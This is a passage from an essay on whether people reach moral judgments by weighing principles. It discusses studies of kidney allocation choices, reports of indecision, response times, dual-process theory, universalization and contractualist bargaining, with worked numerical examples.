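The first two choices have the same difference, 0.02, so the standard model treats them the same. The two-score method distinguishes them and also allows for small improvements. In the first row, the evidence for the strangers would have to fall from 0.38 to 0.24 before she clearly preferred to help her sister.

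However, it does not separate all four of the original cases. A close call between two important considerations counts as conflict, and so does a pair of options she believes are incomparable. The method doesn't represent a refusal to compare, because it assumes she has weighed the evidence on each side.

### Letting people say they are undecided

If people can feel conflicted about a choice, a survey could let them report it. Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision in 20 interviews from an earlier kidney study, each covering three choices between patients. They found hesitation, backtracking or open discomfort in 18 of the interviews, though only eight people showed any of these signs in two or more choices. One participant had to choose between ten more years for a patient with a dependent and twenty for a patient without one, and said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

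Reports of indecision can also be informative. Suppose the only principles are kinship, with weight α, and concern for everyone, with weight 1 − α, and a case sets them against each other at full strength. If a respondent who makes no errors has to choose and picks her sister, we learn only that α is above 0.5. If she can report conflict and does so, we learn that α is between 0.375 and 0.625, a range half as wide. Picking her sister also tells us more when she could have reported conflict, because α must then be at least 0.625.

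Flanigan and Si measured the benefit in simulations with 40 sets of true weights on five features. They first tested the effect of forcing undecided respondents to choose. Some simulated respondents tossed a coin, some followed their most important decisive feature, and some favoured whoever was most like themselves. Fitting a model with ordinary logistic errors to these choices gave weights that were wrong by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, depending on how the respondents chose.

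The resulting decisions were usually still good. On average they lost between 0.5% and 2.6% of the utility at stake, but in the worst single case they lost between 17% and 39%. Respondents who favoured people like themselves caused the largest losses, because their bias always pushed the weights in the same direction.

Allowing respondents to report indecision made learning much faster. With moderate thresholds for indifference and conflict, the total error in the five weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100. A learner that forced a choice still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though its model of respondents' errors was correct. A learner that discarded the undecided answers had the largest error, 0.34. Forcing a choice worked better only when the thresholds were so high that respondents were undecided about almost everything.

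All these gains come from simulations in which respondents reported their own state accurately, apart from some random noise, and a computer picked the most informative questions. Real people might say they are undecided to avoid the effort of thinking, and their reports might be less useful if the questions were chosen at random. The results are a good reason to try the option in a real survey, but we can't tell from them how much it would help.

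### What is left of the objection?

Many people make compromise judgments, as most respondents did in the war dilemma when they sacrificed some civilians to save more soldiers. This is evidence against the idea that moral considerations can never be weighed against each other. But the war dilemma trades lives for lives, which Tetlock and colleagues would call a tragic choice, and Baron and Leshner's participants most readily thought of exceptions of this kind. It doesn't show that the same respondents would put a price on a life. A person who is torn can also pick a middle option to give something to each side, without believing that it is the best one.

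When people refuse to trade one principle for another, their refusal limits how we can interpret the model's weights more than it limits what the model can predict. Suppose a hospital turns down a $1,000,000 transplant for a child and buys equipment instead. An economist can infer an exchange rate from that decision and hundreds like it, even if nobody at the hospital ever compared a child with a scanner. That rate might predict next year's budget quite accurately, but the staff could reasonably deny that it reflects what they think a child is worth.

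The hospital could also ask staff whether they were indifferent or in conflict. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, separating the two hardly affected the speed of learning, but it would affect what the hospital could do with the answers. If the staff don't mind which of two patients goes first, the hospital can choose whichever order is more convenient. If they are torn, it still has to choose, but it can't claim that the staff endorsed the choice.

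## Do people reach moral judgments by weighing principles?

An economist may be able to predict a hospital's budget from an exchange rate between children's lives and scanners, even if nobody at the hospital has ever compared the two. Similarly, a weighted sum might predict a person's choices even if she never weighs anything. The process reading, on which people reach their choices by weighing principles, would then be false of her.

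### Same choices, different processes

Suppose a woman has to decide which of two patients gets a kidney, and she considers one feature at a time without weighing any feature against another. If only one patient has dependents, she picks that one. Otherwise she picks whoever would gain more decades of life, and if both would gain the same number, whoever has waited longer.

Now suppose every patient would gain one, two or three decades and has waited zero, two or four years. An observer can reproduce her choices by giving a patient 15 points for having dependents, 5 for each decade and 1 for each year of waiting. A patient with dependents always scores higher than one without, because the other two features can differ by at most 10 + 4 = 14 points. Likewise, an extra decade outweighs even the largest difference in waiting time, which is worth 4 points. The weighted sum will fit all of these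 choices, however many the observer collects.

The time she takes could reveal more.

| Patient A | Patient B | A's lead in the weighted sum | Features she has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependents, 1 decade, no wait | No dependents, 3 decades, 4-year wait | 20 − 19 = 1 | 1 |
| Dependents, 2 decades, 4-year wait | Dependents, 2 decades, no wait | 29 − 25 = 4 | 3 |

Someone who weighed the features would find the choice in the top row harder, since the totals are so close, but this woman finds it easier because she can stop after checking for dependents.

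### Slower answers to closer dilemmas

Kim and colleagues offer response times as evidence that their model represents how people resolve moral dilemmas. They sampled 1,727 American users of the Moral Machine, with 13 judgments each (22,451 in all). They left out answers that took more than 120 seconds, since users could stop and come back later. For each dilemma, they calculated p, the model's probability that the respondent would make the car swerve, and defined certainty as the distance between p and 0.5, so a dilemma with p = 0.08 has a certainty of 0.42. On average, people answered more slowly when certainty was low.

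This is what we would expect if people weigh principles. Earlier research had found that people take longer to choose between two options when they have less evidence for either, and nearly equal utilities provide little evidence. But Kim and colleagues tested no other explanation, and several would account for the result equally well.

The woman who checks features in order would produce the same pattern. If the patients' features vary independently and every value is equally common, the average lead in the weighted sum is 15 points when she decides by dependents, about 6.7 when she decides by decades and about 2.7 when she decides by waiting time. She therefore takes longer when the lead is smaller, even though she does no weighing. Only unusual pairs of patients, like the one in the top row of the table, can distinguish the two processes.

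Someone who only counts the features on each side may also slow down when the counts are close. Scenes with many different characters take longer to read, and the model's predictions may also be least certain for those scenes. Or some people may follow firm rules, which make them quick and easy to predict, while others have no settled view. The pattern would then come from differences between people, and wouldn't show that any one person takes longer when a decision is close.

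The closeness of a decision is probably not the only thing that affects how long it takes. *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* discusses three dilemmas that divided people almost identically, with 60% to 63% giving the utilitarian answer, but the average decision times were 4.8, 5.7 and 6.1 seconds. This is weak evidence against weighing, because people in a group that splits 60 to 40 may each be quite sure of their answer.

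### Asking people how they decide

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Participants imagined being on a hospital committee, said which facts about patients should count, and then chose one patient from each of three pairs while explaining their reasons. The researchers designed the first pair so that two features the participant had called relevant favoured different patients. The other two pairs came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which many people had changed their answers to these pairs. Flanigan and Si later searched the interviews for signs of indecision.

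Some participants did something close to weighing. Four gave the patients points. One of them counted three advantages for one patient and two for the other, and added that dependents and years of life mattered more than the rest. But eight participants made a difficult choice based on a single feature. One of these decided that the pros and cons cancelled out and picked the patient who had waited longest.

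Ten of the 20 people treated some feature non-linearly, for example by using a threshold. One considered only whether a patient had any dependents, and wouldn't distinguish between one child losing a parent and two because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Four counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years, which the interviewers had told them was the average life expectancy on dialysis.

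Another participant reported putting more weight on waiting time in the last pair than in the one before, because the patients in the last pair were more alike in other ways. Keswani and colleagues treat this as a weight that depends on context. It could also describe an ordinary weighted sum, in which waiting time accounts for a larger share of the total difference when the other differences shrink, even though its weight stays the same.

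Four people changed their opinions during the interview and six expressed uncertainty. One first dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then began to use them as a sign of how well a patient would live after the transplant. This participant doesn't seem to have been applying an existing weight. But the interview may have caused the change by making the participant think about reasons.

At the end, the interviewers described five ways of deciding: following one's gut, minimising regret, maximising satisfaction, applying if-then rules, and adding up weights. Most participants rated the rules and the weights as closest to what they had done, and many chose the weights as the best description. They could say which features mattered more but couldn't give exact numbers. This is hardly evidence against weighing, because people can compare two quantities, such as the weights of two bags, without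 being able to put a number on either.

With 20 participants and three choices each, the interviews can't show how common any of these methods is. Some participants also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. And people may give reasons that sound respectable instead of their real ones.

Research on other kinds of choice gives mixed evidence about how far to trust people's reports of how they decide. In the studies in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, the weights people reported correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.57 to 0.86 on average. Between a third and a half of participants identified their whole method correctly, two to three times as many as would be expected by chance. But when parents chose between schools in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, the importance they said they gave each feature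 correlated with the fitted weights at only 0.39 on average. If they had followed their stated weights, about 16% of their choices would have differed. People seem to know a fair amount about how they decide, but not enough for an interview to establish how a particular person made a choice.

### Simplifying before adding

Cousins and colleagues drew on earlier decision-making research to build a two-stage model that can represent rules like those people described in the interviews. In the first stage, editing, a person simplifies or transforms each feature. She may ignore it, apply a threshold, or let each further unit count for less. In the second stage, she combines the edited features to choose a patient. How she edits one feature can depend on the value of another. For example, years of life might matter only for patients without dependents.

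Editing differs from an ordinary weight. For example, a woman might give a patient 1 point for each decade gained and a flat 1.5 points for having any dependents. A linear model would instead give w points for each dependent.

| Patient A | Patient B | Her scores, A and B | Linear scores, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dependent, 1 decade | No dependents, 2 decades | 2.5 and 2 | w + 1 and 2 |
| 2 dependents, 1 decade | 1 dependent, 2 decades | 2.5 and 3.5 | 2w + 1 and w + 2 |

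She prefers A in the top row and B in the bottom row. No value of w can reproduce this, because A's lead in the linear model is w − 1 in both rows. If her choices follow the logistic formula with b = 1, she picks A about 62% of the time in the top row and 27% in the bottom row. A linear model fitted to equal numbers of her choices from each row could at best predict 45% for both.

Cousins and colleagues tested their model on data from the kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues, which had about 383 choices from each of 15 people in one study and about 330 from each of 40 people in the other. They fitted a separate model to each person on 70% of that person's choices and tested it on the other 30%. The best version of the two-stage model predicted 90% of the test choices in both studies, practically the same as the linear model's 90% and 89%. For five simulated decision-makers that followed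 known rules, such as thresholds or counting the features in a patient's favour, the two-stage model predicted 89% of choices and the linear model 85%.

The simulations show that the method can find thresholds where they exist. We can't tell from the real data whether people used them, because both models predict so well. Overall accuracy isn't a very sensitive test of this. Patients in these studies had zero, one or two dependents, and a random pair has only a 2 in 9 chance of matching a patient who has one with a patient who has two. In the other pairs, the numbers are equal or one patient has none, so both models agree on which patient dependents favour. A researcher who wanted to know whether someone uses the threshold would do better to ask that person many questions like the two in the table.

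Even if the two-stage model is right, people may still weigh features. In the version that Cousins and colleagues fitted, people add up the edited features, so editing changes what they weigh. The general theory also allows other rules in the second stage, and one of them, deciding by the most important feature on which the options differ, would replace weighing.

### Emotion and reasoning

The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed that moral judgments come from two kinds of mental process. *Moral judgment as information processing* describes the pair of dilemmas that inspired his theory. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the switch case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, someone can stop it by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Either act would save five people and kill one, but most people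 approve only of using the switch.

According to Greene, judgments that express rights and duties come mainly from automatic emotional responses, while judgments that favour the greater good come from controlled reasoning. *On the Wrong Track* points out that these are separate claims, so evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

Decision times seem to support him. *Action Modulates the Conscious Reasoning Process of Moral Judgment* reports an experiment in which participants judged proposed solutions to moral dilemmas. When the solution involved doing harm, they took 6.6 seconds on average to approve of it and 2.9 seconds to reject it. When it involved allowing harm, the averages were 4.4 and 3.3 seconds. Those who approved may have had to overcome an emotional reaction, but weighing could produce the same times. If most people put a large penalty on doing harm, those who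 approve of it will mostly have found the decision close, which would slow them down.

Giving people a second task, such as memorising a string of digits, should distinguish the two accounts better. Suppose someone gives the utilitarian answer 80% of the time in one dilemma and 20% of the time in another. If the distraction only makes her weighing less precise, both figures should move towards 50%. Halving b in the logistic formula, for example, changes them to 67% and 33%. If the distraction instead suppresses controlled reasoning and leaves her emotional responses alone, both figures should fall.

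*Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* cites several studies in which cognitive load made utilitarian answers less common, but describes the question as still in dispute. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 results from studies with 14,003 participants in total. Participants were distracted, hurried, tired out beforehand, or prompted to think in a particular way. The overall effect was in the direction Greene predicted but was not statistically significant, and the same was true for personal dilemmas alone, which are often considered the best test. The response-time evidence is also shaky. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes later research in which the slowest answers were refusals to act in impersonal dilemmas, a pattern the theory doesn't obviously explain.

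If Greene is right, an emotional response replaces weighing in some judgments, while people weigh outcomes in others. A milder version of the theory would treat the emotion as an input to the weighing, so that revulsion at pushing the man counts heavily against doing it, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. The milder version fits better with the war dilemma, where many people compromised and chose to kill some civilians, which they would not have done if their emotional response had simply ruled out killing civilians.

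### What if everyone felt free to do it?

Max Kleiman-Weiner, who helped develop the theory of weighted principles, has also worked on accounts that give moral reasoning more structure. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020), participants read about 20 people on holiday who fish in a lake. A powerful new hook does no harm if fewer than three people use it, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows nobody else will.

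In one version, the others have no interest in the hook. In the other, they would all like to use it but refrain because they worry about the fish. Either way, John catches more fish and nobody loses anything. A utility function based only on actual outcomes should therefore rate his choice equally in both versions. But 76% of participants found it acceptable when the others weren't interested, and only 44% did when they were. These figures cover 608 people who read this story or one of four similar ones. The researchers had excluded almost 400 other recruits for failing questions about what they had read.

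Levine and colleagues explain the difference by universalization: people ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. (They don't ask what would happen if everyone actually did it, which would make it wrong to be a dentist.) The formula is

P(acceptable) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(U(n) − U(0)) + c))

where n is the number of people who would use the hook if they felt free to, U(n) is the total utility if they all did, and U(0) is the total if nobody did. The constant c allows for a general tendency to approve or disapprove.

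Apart from c, this is the same logistic formula as before. Universalization therefore still compares utilities, but those of two imaginary worlds rather than of the outcomes John can actually bring about. It doesn't specify how much each person's welfare counts in those worlds. In a variant where John runs tour boats and wouldn't suffer if the fish died out, participants still took the effect on the fishermen into account.

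In another experiment, only a minority of participants reasoned this way, even though the story was designed to bring out universalization. Participants judged John's act six times, with a different number of interested people each time. Of them, 55% always approved, 18% always disapproved, and 27% changed their answers, mostly when the number of interested people passed the point at which the fish would start to suffer, as the formula predicts.

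### What would the others agree to?

Contractualism is the view that an act is permissible if everyone it affects could reasonably agree to it. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making*, tested whether ordinary people think this way. In their story, a rich stranger offers Hank $1 million to paint his neighbour's house blue while the neighbour is away and can't be contacted. Participants most often said that Hank should accept the offer and share the money with the neighbour. Fewer thought he should refuse, keep all the money or give it to charity.

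In a further experiment, 360 people judged whether Hank could accept various offers for various kinds of damage, from painting a mailbox to demolishing the house. Another 100 said how much money they would want before agreeing to each kind. The researchers' model compares the utility of the offer with the utility of a sum that would satisfy about 90% of people. In this model, utility rises more slowly than money, so $1 million has only ten times the utility of $100. The model's predictions correlated with the judgments at 0.935, although the researchers had estimated some of its parameters from the same judgments.

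Like universalization, the imagined bargain supplies an input to the moral judgment. People work out what the neighbour would accept and compare it with the offer. Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, give agreement a larger role. They argue that because people rarely have time to negotiate, they use shortcuts that usually lead to results similar to those of negotiation. One shortcut is to maximise weighted welfare, with weights that are open to negotiation. An employee who is angry because his boss celebrated a colleague's birthday and forgot his own may be demanding a higher weight for his welfare.

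On this view, agreement sets the weights, which would help explain why they change with the setting. A kindergarten teacher puts his pupils first in class and his parents first when he visits them, because he has agreed to look after the pupils only at school. The parent who chaperones a school trip has likewise taken on a duty to all the children. But on the same view, the duty to provide for one's own children probably comes from evolution, without any reasoning about agreements, so a parent's kin weight would need a different explanation.

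Bargaining can also lead to a different result from adding up welfare. Suppose Ann and Bert have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to Ann and $2 to Bert. Giving all ten to Bert produces the largest total, $20, but Ann has no reason to agree. A standard theory of bargaining, which John Nash published in 1950, instead selects the division that maximises the product of their gains, which is five tokens each (5 × 10 = 50).

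No fixed weights on Ann's and Bert's dollars would single out this division. But the division that maximises the product of the gains also maximises the sum of their logarithms, so a model that adds two curved utilities would produce it too. An observer who saw only the equal division couldn't tell whether the person who made it had imagined a negotiation or weighed one gain against the other.

### Could the weighing be unconscious?

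Defenders of the process reading can accept that people rarely notice themselves weighing anything. Someone who says only years of life mattered may have weighed every feature unconsciously and then reported the one that decided the choice. Guzmán and colleagues, for instance, attribute the compromises in the war dilemma to an unconscious system. The kidney interviews don't rule out unconscious weighing.

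Levine and colleagues end their paper about Hank by suggesting a weaker position, that the task of moral judgment may be to maximise utility in a broad sense, while the mind uses rules, imagined bargains or direct calculation depending on the situation. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) similarly treats ethical theories as strategies that suit different demands on a limited mind. This view may well be true, but accepting it means giving up the process reading for every judgment that someone reaches by a rule. If a defender instead says that any process that produces the right choices must contain hidden weighing, the process reading adds nothing to the as-if reading.

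The claim about unconscious weighing therefore needs predictions that could fail. An experimenter could hide the facts about each patient and let participants reveal whichever they wanted. Someone who decides after looking only at dependents can't have weighed the patients' actual waiting times, consciously or not. If most people stopped after one or two features whenever those were enough to decide, weighing would be a poor account of how they decided. Looking at every feature would be consistent with weighing but wouldn't prove it.

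Another test is to change a feature that cannot alter the decision. In the top row of the first table, the woman chooses patient A because only A has dependents. If patient B's wait falls from four years to none, A's lead in the weighted sum grows from 1 point to 5. Someone who weighs the features should then choose faster, even if she doesn't know that waiting time affected her, while someone who checks them in order should take as long as before.

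Finally, researchers could ask about the same trade-off in a different form. Keswani and colleagues suggest leaving one of a patient's features blank and asking the participant to fill in the value that would make the two patients equal. They note that earlier studies of economic preferences found that answers of this kind differed from choices. For example, a woman's choices might imply 1.5 points for having dependents and 1 point per decade gained. By those weights, a patient without dependents would have to gain 2.5 decades to equal a patient with dependents who would gain one decade. If she consistently writes four decades, the weights inferred from her choices did not produce that answer. A defender of the model who replies that she used different weights for the new task has to say what determines them.
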